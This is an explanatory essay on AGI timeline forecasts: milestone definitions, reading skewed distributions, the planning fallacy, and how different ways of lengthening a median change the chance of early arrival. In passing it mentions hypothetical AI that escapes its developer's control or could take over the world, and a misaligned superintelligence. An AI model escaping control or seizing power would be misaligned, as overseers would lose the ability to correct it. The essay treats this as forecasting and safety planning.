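# How lengthening the median AGI forecast affects the chance of early arrival and safety planning

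## Timeline forecasts and the correction for schedule optimism

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most discussed level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Governments, research funders and people choosing a career use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

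The forecasts differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares two well-known positions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a 50% chance that AI will have automated all remote work by 2045.

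Many people suspect that forecasts of early AGI reflect schedule optimism, the habit of expecting a project to finish sooner than it will, and they usually correct for it by adding years. This correction can make the median forecast much later and still leave a substantial chance that AGI arrives within a few years. People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about how much that chance should influence their plans.

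### Milestones

A forecast date means little unless the milestone is specified. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two milestones sound almost the same, but the median answers are 69 years apart.

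The AI Futures Project, which publishes and regularly revises AI forecasts, mostly avoids the word AGI for this reason and uses narrower milestones. The nearest is the Automated Coder (AC). In the plain-language definition from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A more demanding milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding ability, an SAR has "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

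Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or surpasses the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. In the project's model, an AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. When the project's members write "AGI" on a chart, they mean TED-AI.

Ord uses the term transformative AI, which he defines by its effects on the world. Loosely, it means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One person's dates for AC and for transformative AI can be years apart, so comparing one forecaster's AC date with another's AGI date may suggest a disagreement that does not exist.

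Forecasts can also be conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) keeps the same concept of AC, but the AI Futures Project's dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Anyone who wants a date for the actual world has to adjust for that assumption, separately from any correction for schedule optimism.

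### How to read a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution is a set of probabilities, adding to one, over the dates at which a stated milestone might arrive. Suppose a forecaster divides up the future like this (the numbers are invented):

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 15% | 25% |
| Year 3 | 12% | 37% |
| Year 4 | 8% | 45% |
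| Year 5 | 5% | 50% |
| Years 6–10 | 20% | 70% |
| Years 11–20 | 18% | 88% |
| Years 21–40 | 12% | 100% |

The running total is the cumulative distribution, the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each period. Planners will usually want this column because it gives the chance of arrival by a given date. The early-arrival probability is the running total at the end of a stated short window. For a three-year window, it is 37%.

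People often compress a distribution into one number, and they have several to choose from. The mode is the single most likely year, here year 2. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, here the end of year 5. The mean is the average arrival time, with each period weighted by its probability. Taking the midpoint of each period, it comes to

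0.10 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.12 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 7.5 + 0.18 × 15 + 0.12 × 30 ≈ 8.9 years.

So "year 2", "five years" and "about nine years" are all fair summaries of one person's beliefs.

The three numbers differ because the distribution is skewed to the right, with a hump in the near future and a long tail of later dates. Nearly all published AGI forecasts have this shape because AGI cannot arrive before today but there is no firm limit on how late it could arrive. Growth in computing power and research staff also slows the further ahead one projects, as a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog notes, and this spreads the uncertainty over more years.

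The mean is very sensitive to the tail. If the forecaster in the table moved the last 12% from years 21–40 to years 41–60, the mean would rise from 8.9 years to 11.3, but the mode, the median and every running total up to year 20 would stay the same. A forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive has no finite mean. In practice, people therefore quote medians and modes, and do not always say which they are using.

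### Why a single year misleads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, publishes a full probability distribution for when TED-AI will arrive. Ord reproduces the version from early 2026 (Kokotajlo has since moved it earlier). Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

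Ord also splits this distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The cumulative probability is therefore 63% by the end of the next term and 76% by the end of the following one. A government that planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore 65% of the probability.

When Kokotajlo says "2030", he means there is about an even chance of arrival by that date, but most listeners hear a deadline. Ord suspects that people told "four years" will understand something like three to five, and that they treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see half of all median dates pass without the event, and Ord expects the people who named such a year, and perhaps the wider community around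 them, to lose credibility when that happens.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario of AI progress. The year in its title was the group's mode, or single most likely year, at the time of publication. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added that November. When the group released a new model, several newspapers reported that its members had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes the mistakes in this coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind, either a median or the model's output with every parameter at its median value (which can differ from the median of the full set of simulations).

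Comparing the mode of Kokotajlo's earlier AGI forecast with the median of his later one overstates how far his forecast moved. The earlier mode was 2027 and the January 2026 median was December 2030, which suggests a delay of about three and a half years. But the earlier median was 2028, so the median moved later by only about two and a half years. Both figures treat a bare year as its midpoint.

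### The argument from late projects

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced it to an "internal approach", in which planners think through the parts of the job in front of them and neglect the record of comparable jobs. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found it among students, who expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Hofstadter's law is the joke version, from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): a task takes longer than you expect, even after you have allowed for Hofstadter's law. Hofstadter's own example was computer chess. People used to put a machine world champion ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years off. (The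 computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997.)

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. With ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Planners who know this and add a margin for delays still tend to add too little, because they anchor on the original date. Kahneman and Tversky instead recommend an "external approach", which bases the estimate on how long similar projects usually take, without trying to foresee what will go wrong.

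The argument for correcting AGI forecasts is that complex projects run late, and building AGI is a complex project, perhaps the most complex anyone has attempted. By this reasoning, anyone who has forecast a date for AGI should move it later.

Working forecasters make a similar correction for unknown unknowns, which are factors missing from a forecast that could delay the milestone or bring it forward. They mostly expect delay. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Eli Lifland's parameters, gave a median for AC of late 2030. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations in the model and for possible data shortages, and moved the 90% point from 2062 to 2085. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead wrote that unknown unknowns "should shift the median later", and partly for this reason lowered the model's 70%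 chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from the same model in December 2025. He kept the median and widened the distribution on both sides, giving 9% to AGI by the end of 2026 and 6% to no AGI by 2050. Doubt about a model is a reason to spread probability out, but shifting it mainly to later dates requires a further argument.

The planning fallacy provides only part of such an argument, because it concerns people's own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, the observers guessed too late. Most AGI forecasters are observers in this sense. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found a similar split. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public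 expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts also underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies, who run the projects, were too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months of results cannot settle when AGI will arrive, but they make it hard to assume that any given forecast is too early.

The external approach also needs a class of similar projects, and it is not obvious which projects are similar to AGI. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record behind it, and AGI looks more like that cure than like a construction project. AGI also has no construction schedule to overrun. Much AGI forecasting extends measured trends, and a trend fitted to past progress already includes the delays of the years it covers.

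I would not call these objections fatal to the correction.

Trends can change, and models leave out bottlenecks. Lifland also has some evidence from experience for forecasting later than the model. In April 2025, Lifland set a median of 2030 for a milestone similar to AC when the model's output was December 2028, and later judged that 2030 looked closer to the truth.

### What a later median leaves open

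Even if the correction is right and the median should move later, whether by three years or by ten, the forecaster still has to work out how likely arrival is within the next three years. A median beyond those three years implies only that this early-arrival probability is at most 50%. The forecaster in the table has a median of five years and an early-arrival probability of 37%. Another forecaster with the same median could put 2% on each of the first three years and 44% on the next two combined, giving an early-arrival probability of 6%. How much a correction lowers the early-arrival probability depends on which part of the distribution it takes probability from.

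Some decisions depend on the chance of early arrival. In Ord's Forethought essay, a mayor hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be wrong to carry on as if it will not erupt, even if the median eruption date is decades away. Someone founding a new research field has more reason to care about the later part of the distribution, because the field may take many years to produce results.

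People who agree on the probabilities can still plan differently. Some would give later arrival more weight, since large projects tend to run late and slow-building work would then have time to produce results. Others would plan mainly for early arrival, even if it is less likely, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord and others would spread effort across early and late arrival, because the evidence is not enough to tell which is coming and each requires different work.

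## How different ways of lengthening a forecast change the chance of early arrival

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, then moves the median to eight years to correct for the planning fallacy. Many different distributions have a median of eight years, including those produced by the five corrections below. Any of these corrections could be described in conversation as "adding three years". The chance of AGI within three years was 26% before the correction. Afterwards it is between 0% and 27%, depending on the method.

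### The starting forecast

The forecaster's distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time to AGI follows a bell curve. Like most published forecasts, it has a hump and a long right tail. It is also symmetric in ratios to the median, so, for example, arrival in less than half the median time is as likely as arrival after more than twice the median time.

Two numbers define the curve. One is the median, here 5 years. The other is the log standard deviation, here 0.8, which measures the spread. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, the forecaster gives a 68% chance that AGI takes between 5 ÷ 2.2 and 5 × 2.2 years, or roughly 2 to 11 years. The chance of arrival within t years is

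P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t ÷ median) ÷ log standard deviation ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z (any spreadsheet will compute it). For three years this comes to

Φ( ln(3 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.8 ) = Φ(−0.64) ≈ 26%.

The same formula gives a 2% chance of AGI within one year, 50% within five and 72% within eight. Moving the median to eight years means lowering that 72% to 50%, so every correction must shift a net 22 percentage points from the first eight years to later ones. Those points don't have to come from the first three years.

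### Five ways to reach a median of eight years

The most literal correction adds three years to every possible arrival date. An arrival in year 1 becomes an arrival in year 4, and year 10 becomes year 13. AGI within three years of today would then have to be an arrival at time zero on the old curve:

P(T + 3 ≤ 3) = P(T ≤ 0) = 0%.

Adding three years to every possible arrival date implies that AGI within the next three years is impossible. Few people would say so if asked directly, but anyone who cancels near-term preparations on hearing that timelines have slipped by three years is reasoning this way. A fixed delay makes sense if the forecaster has discovered an extra three-year step that every path to AGI requires and nobody has started.

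The planning fallacy suggests multiplying instead, because large projects tend to overrun by more than small ones. The students in the thesis study by Buehler and colleagues took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, which happens to be the factor needed here (8 ÷ 5 = 1.6). After the stretch, an arrival within three years corresponds to an arrival within 3 ÷ 1.6 = 1.875 years on the old curve:

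Φ( ln(1.875 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.8 ) = Φ(−1.23) ≈ 11%.

A forecaster who distrusts the whole forecast can keep it and add a slow scenario. With probability w, some unknown obstacle puts AGI decades away, and otherwise the old forecast holds. The chance of arrival by any near date then shrinks by the factor 1 − w. The eight-year chance has to fall from 72% to 50%, so

1 − w = 50 ÷ 72 ≈ 0.69, which makes w about 31%.

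The chance of arrival within three years becomes 0.69 × 26% ≈ 18%. Doubts about unknown unknowns often take this form, in which either the model is roughly right and early arrival is as likely as before, or the model is missing something big.

A forecaster can also lengthen the median while keeping the chance of arrival within three years at 26%. The old forecast put 24 percentage points between year 3 and year 5. The forecaster can spread those points over years 3 to 8 and move all later probability to after year 8. The total by year 8 is then 26% + 24% = 50%, so the median is eight years.

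This correction suits someone who trusts the current trend for a few years and expects it to weaken. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, holds roughly this view. Developers have been increasing the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold a year, and Patel argues that limits on chips, electricity and money will end this growth after 2030, when the yearly probability of AGI "craters". His median date for AI that learns on the job as well as a human was 2032. He also calls a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and says that preparing for one makes sense.

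The remaining correction treats the old forecast as overconfident as well as too early. The forecaster moves the median to 8 and doubles the log standard deviation to 1.6:

Φ( ln(3 ÷ 8) ÷ 1.6 ) = Φ(−0.61) ≈ 27%.

Early arrival is slightly more likely than before, even though the median is three years later. This requires a much wider distribution, with a 68% range from under 2 years to about 40. With a log standard deviation of 1.2, the chance of arrival within three years would be 21%, and the log standard deviation has to reach about 1.54 to bring it back to the original 26%. A very wide lognormal also raises the chance of AGI within one year from 2% to 10%, which a forecaster familiar with today's systems might reject. A forecaster who wants more uncertainty in both directions can draw the early part of the distribution by hand.

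| Correction | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 26% | 50% | 96% | 5 years |
| Delay every date by 3 years | 0% | 0% | 13% | 94% | 8 years |
| Multiply every duration by 1.6 | under 1% | 11% | 28% | 87% | 8 years |
| Put 31% on arrival decades away | 2% | 18% | 35% | 66% | 8 years |
| Keep years 0–3, spread the next 24 points over years 3–8 | 2% | 26% | 36% | 50% or more | 8 years |
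| Widen both sides (log standard deviation 1.6) | 10% | 27% | 38% | 72% | 8 years |

The 36% assumes that the forecaster spreads the 24 points evenly, and the 66% assumes that "decades away" means more than 20 years.

The twenty-year column matters to anyone who treats a later median as the same thing as general caution about AI. Adding a fixed delay to the forecast rules out AGI in the next three years but still makes it nearly certain within twenty. Adding a slow scenario keeps most of the chance of early arrival and leaves a one-in-three chance that AGI is more than twenty years away.

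### Which years lose probability

A median only caps the chance of arrival by any earlier date at 50%, and it doesn't change when probability moves between dates on the same side of it. The original forecast's median would stay at five years if every arrival after year 5 were delayed by ten years, though the mean would rise. It would also stay at five years if the 26% chance of arrival in the first three years were moved to years 4 and 5, which would leave no chance of early arrival.

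To make the median later, the forecaster has to move some probability from before the old median to after it. In the worked example, the fixed delay moves 37 percentage points past year 5, the stretch 22, the slow scenario 15, the spreading-out of years 3 to 5 about 14, and the widening about 12. The chance of early arrival depends much more on which years lose those points than on how many points move. Under the stretch, the first three years lose 15 points. Under the slow scenario they lose 8, because every year loses the same fraction of its probability. When the forecaster spreads out years 3 to 5, the first three years lose nothing.

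Someone who hears that a forecast has lengthened can often work out which correction the forecaster made from two or three points on the old and new curves:

- After a fixed delay, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates all move by the same number of years.
- After a stretch, the waiting times to those dates all grow by the same ratio.
- After adding a slow scenario, the chances of arrival by any near date all fall by the same proportion.
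- After enough widening, the 10% date moves closer while the 90% date moves away. In the example they go from 1.8 and 14 years to 1.0 and 62.

### Forecasts built from stages

Many AGI forecasts add up the time AI will take to automate coding, then the rest of AI research, then other cognitive work. AGI arrives early only if every stage goes quickly, so evidence that one stage is unlikely to be quick can greatly reduce the chance of early arrival while barely changing the median.

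In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lengthened a forecast for full automation of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than AGI. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave it a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After watching AI progress during 2025, Greenblatt lowered the first to about 15% and the second to 45%.

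| Full automation of AI research and development | Early 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

Ten percentage points of probability moved out of the early years, cutting the chance of early arrival by two fifths, from 25% to 15%. Half of that probability moved into the next four years. Only the other half moved past the old median, so someone who followed only the median would have noticed little change.

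Greenblatt reasoned that full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI that could, by the start of 2028, complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance, because the length of task that AI can handle would have to double every 96 days rather than the roughly 170 Greenblatt expected. After that, automating all research engineering would probably take well over a year, and going from there to all AI research might take another 3 to 18 months. A slow first stage would therefore leave too little time to finish in 2028, but enough to finish in 2032.

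The chance of early arrival also rose again quickly. By spring 2026, AI systems were completing software projects that would take a person months, provided the results were easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double the earlier 15%.

Adding the stages' medians also underestimates the median total time when the distributions have long right tails, as Greenblatt explains in a note to the 2026 forecasts. Each stage has some chance of taking very long, and one very slow stage is enough to make the total slow.

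Suppose the five years in the worked example are split into two independent stages, each with a median of 2.5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The stage medians add up to five years, but the median of the total is about 5.7. The chance of finishing both stages within three years is roughly half the original 26%. So a forecaster who realises that one step is really two gets a later median and a much lower chance of early arrival, even before allowing for schedule optimism.

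This holds in full only if the stages are independent. If a fast first stage always meant an equally fast second one, the total would go back to a median of five years and a 26% chance within three. Greenblatt expects the stages of AI progress to be correlated in this way, with faster progress after milestones that arrive early, so the true effect lies between these two cases.

The same arithmetic can mislead people who estimate the wait between two milestones by subtracting one published median from the other. Greenblatt's medians for "AI R&D parity" and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart. (A company reaches parity when it would rather fire everyone doing AI research than go back to the AI of 2020.) But Greenblatt's median for the wait between the two, if parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75 years. Someone who sees parity arrive and then counts on 3.5 years to prepare would expect twice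 as much time as Greenblatt does.

### Reading published forecasts

A stretch is the easiest correction to connect with evidence because it corresponds to a pace of progress. If progress runs at 62.5% of the expected speed, everything takes 1.6 times as long. The AI Futures Project measures pace against its *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and calculated that a pace of 75% would put AC in mid-2027. In April, the project had used 65%, which put AC in 2028. In the worked example, a pace of 75% would move the median from 5 years to 6.7 and lower the chance of arrival within three years from 26% to 16%.

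That does not mean anyone should stretch the project's forecasts by these factors. *AI 2027* described faster progress than its writers' median forecasts, so progress can lag behind the scenario and still match what they expected.

Two distributions in Ord's Forethought essay, his own and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 (described earlier), also differ by something close to a stretch.

| Chance of arrival | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Ord, transformative AI | Ratio |
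|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 1 year | within 3 years | 3 |
| 50% | within 4 years | within 12 years (2038) | 3 |
| 90% | within about 25 years | within 100 years | 4 |

The ratios only describe the shapes of the two forecasts, because Ord did not make his by correcting Kokotajlo's and the milestones differ. They still show how much the method of correction matters. Ord's median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's. If Ord's curve were Kokotajlo's with eight years added to every date, it would give transformative AI no chance before 2034, but Ord gives it 10% within three years and about 20% within five.

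Ord found the same pattern in forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. The three curves had the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. They overlapped heavily even though their medians were far apart.

Halstead's adjustment in August 2026 looks more like adding a slow scenario than a fixed delay. Halstead cut the model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and, Lifland and colleagues report, its probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These are proportional cuts of about 14% and 11%, close to the equal proportional cuts that a slow scenario with a weight of one eighth would produce. A fixed delay would not fit, because the model's curve is much flatter by 2035 than around 2030. A delay long enough to take ten points off the 2030 figure would take far fewer off the 2035 one.

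If Halstead's correction scaled down the probabilities of earlier dates in the same way, it reduced the probability of early arrival by only about an eighth. The published figures do not show whether it did. Halstead cited unknown unknowns and a possible bottleneck in making AI reliable and aligned as reasons for later dates, and rising investment and better-than-expected research skill in AI systems as reasons for earlier ones.

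Lifland made adjustments for a similar reason. In April 2025, Lifland adjusted the median from December 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project later attributed this to "some weight on the model being confused", missing factors, and other methods that pointed to later dates. These reasons describe a slow scenario, but the two medians alone cannot show how the chance of arrival in the early years changed.

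More of the curve is available for December 2025, when Lifland again forecast later than the model. Counting from that month, the median wait for AC went from about 5 years to 6.5, a ratio of 1.3. The wait for the 90% date went from about 36 years to 59, a ratio of 1.6. The correction stretched the tail more than the middle, which again fits extra weight on very slow paths. The AI Futures Project also gives Lifland's 10% date after the correction: mid-2027, only a year and a half away. (Kokotajlo's adjustment to the same model that month, described earlier, was a widening without any change to the median.)

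The model extrapolates the length of software task that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, and assumes that each doubling takes a little less time than the one before. A slow scenario might instead have doublings at a steady rate. When Kokotajlo made this change and kept his other parameters, AC moved five years later, to 2034. Someone unsure which assumption is right can give weight to both, which produces a later median than the fast version alone but keeps much of the early probability.

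Correcting how a model works can reduce the chance of early arrival much more. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model with the one released that December, the median for a superhuman coder (a milestone slightly more demanding than AC) moved five years later. The chance of arrival by the old median date fell from 50% to 9%, which is below the 13% that remains by the old median after a fixed delay in the worked example.

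About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it has fully automated coding. The rest came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, modelling the computing power that experiments need, and updated parameters. Changes like these slow almost every simulated path, including the fast ones, whereas giving some probability to a slow scenario makes the fast paths less likely without slowing them.

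Forecasters sometimes move the near years by a fixed amount, though the clearest recent case shortened the timeline. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reported that by July each judgement had moved earlier "by one notch", to 2026, 2027 and 2028. The late end of his forecast did not change, and he still saw a "very real chance" of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s.

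Shifting a forecast by one year changes the chance of early arrival a lot when the cutoff is near the distribution's peak. In the worked example, moving every date a year earlier raises the chance of AGI within three years from 26% to 39%, and moving every date a year later lowers it to 13%.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for AC show how loosely the near and far parts of a distribution can be connected. Lifland and colleagues published these dates:

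| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the same chance of AC by January 2027, although their medians are 14 months apart and their 90% dates are almost 20 years apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070, but his median was still no more than three years and five months from the date of his forecast.

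## The case for giving later arrival more weight

Most people who give later arrival more weight accept that AGI could come early, but they think forecasts of early arrival leave out a lot of work, and that preparing for a date that then passes does real damage. They disagree about what will be slow. Steve Newman expects AI research itself to take longer than any model of it implies. Ege Erdil expects the growth behind AI progress to slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect quick progress in the laboratory, but think people and organisations will take decades to absorb it.

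### Steps missing from the model

Newman is a software entrepreneur whose company, Writely, built what became Google Docs. His essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* came out in April 2025, the same month as the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2027* estimates that human researchers would need about a century to get from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI speeds up the research so that this takes about a year.

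Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about jobs in which only some parts get faster. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ( (1 − p) + p ÷ s ).

If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times. Even if that 90% took no time, it could not exceed 10 times. Newman suspects that many parts of AI research will not speed up much, and that the model behind *AI 2027* is too simple to include them.

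Newman then adds Hofstadter's law as a prior, an assumption made before looking at the details. People who have run large software projects know that steps nobody listed can take up much of the schedule, and a forecast built from a list of steps can miss such steps too.

Hofstadter's law gives no number of years, though, and applies equally to a forecast of fifty years and a forecast of two. Kokotajlo has answered similar lists of bottlenecks by asking why they should add up to a decade rather than a month or a century. The point about speed-ups is more specific, and a smaller estimate of them was one reason the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave later dates.

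### Trends that slow down

Erdil makes a case for later arrival that does not depend on forgotten steps. In an April 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he explained his 2045 median for the automation of all remote work and gave roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. Many people with shorter forecasts say they are extending a trend. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so Erdil chose revenue as the trend to extend.

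Erdil estimated that people in jobs that can be done remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He took that as the revenue at which AI would have automated those jobs, and projected when sales of Nvidia's chips would reach it. They would take seven or eight years if they keep growing exponentially, but centuries if they grow in a straight line, as they had since early 2023. Erdil considered the straight-line projection clearly too pessimistic and preferred a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

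Erdil wrote that allowing for any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. A simplified version of the calculation gives that claim less support. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion would take 7.6 doublings. The simplified version assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
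|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

A mild slowdown adds only about three years, so the conclusion that AGI is decades away depends on a strong slowdown. Erdil cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since then, adjusted for inflation.

AI could escape this pattern if it improved its own software so fast that it hardly needed more hardware. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that software progress would speed up tenfold in this way for at least a few months during the following decade. He thinks experiments need computing power and real-world data as well as clever researchers, though he called his arguments for this "not very strong".

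Erdil also expects AI to need a lot of hardware to do everyone's remote work. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. On current trends in chip prices, the world could afford ten times that in about 20 years by spending $10 trillion a year. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to world economic output per person. Erdil took this as a sign that AI was not yet much more productive than an ordinary worker.

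Erdil's forecast has since moved earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Although Erdil is one of the main advocates of long timelines, he also gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in AI progress) will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Both men told Patel that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either was high enough to demand a serious plan.

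### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only go so fast, so a sudden gain in AI's abilities need not cause a sudden change in how organisations work.

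Narayanan illustrated the lag with figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. O'Reilly reports that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users had been using the company's reasoning models on a given day. The models were available, but most people had not changed their habits.

This argument concerns when AI will transform the economy, while most AGI forecasts concern when AI will reach a given level of capability. A company could build AI that matches experts at nearly all cognitive work, and the economy could still need twenty years to reorganise. Whether that delay is reassuring depends on the danger. Mass unemployment requires employers to adopt AI, but a system that escapes its developer's control could cause harm without being widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to deal with misuse either. In the Knight First Amendment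 Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they distinguish their argument about jobs, which depends on diffusion, from their argument about safety, which depends on society building up its defences.

They describe their prediction as the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Someone could therefore accept the whole thesis without learning how likely early arrival is.

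The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, within 2 to 10 years. The Project expects the resulting systems to be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

In 2025, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to slow diffusion. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

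In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to get early warning of it. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. If that gap closes, their framework gives less reason to expect a slow course.

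### The cost of acting too early

One practical argument for giving later arrival more weight is the risk of writing rules too early. In a paper on international security risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) said governments face a dilemma because AI abilities are advancing fast but the key risks are speculative and poorly understood. The worry about acting too soon applies even to pressing companies to follow voluntary safety standards. A rule written before anyone knows what a dangerous system looks like may regulate the wrong thing, and companies will have organised themselves around it by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

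Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their main example is nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI. It relies on a single chokepoint, and if that fails, little else protects society. They would rather spread defences widely, so that a misused model does less damage. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience now rather than wait, because those that don't may later be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

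Delay also has downsides, and Kapoor and colleagues object to preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself. They mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan worries about people who stop building skills because they expect AI to replace them within a few years. If AI instead amplifies what skilled people can do, those who stopped will have wasted the best time to learn.

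Forecasters can also lose credibility when a named year passes without AGI, even if they are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster correctly warns of a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within a stated period. If the forecaster gives three independent warnings of this kind, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that AGI arrives in none of the three periods and the public hears three false alarms.

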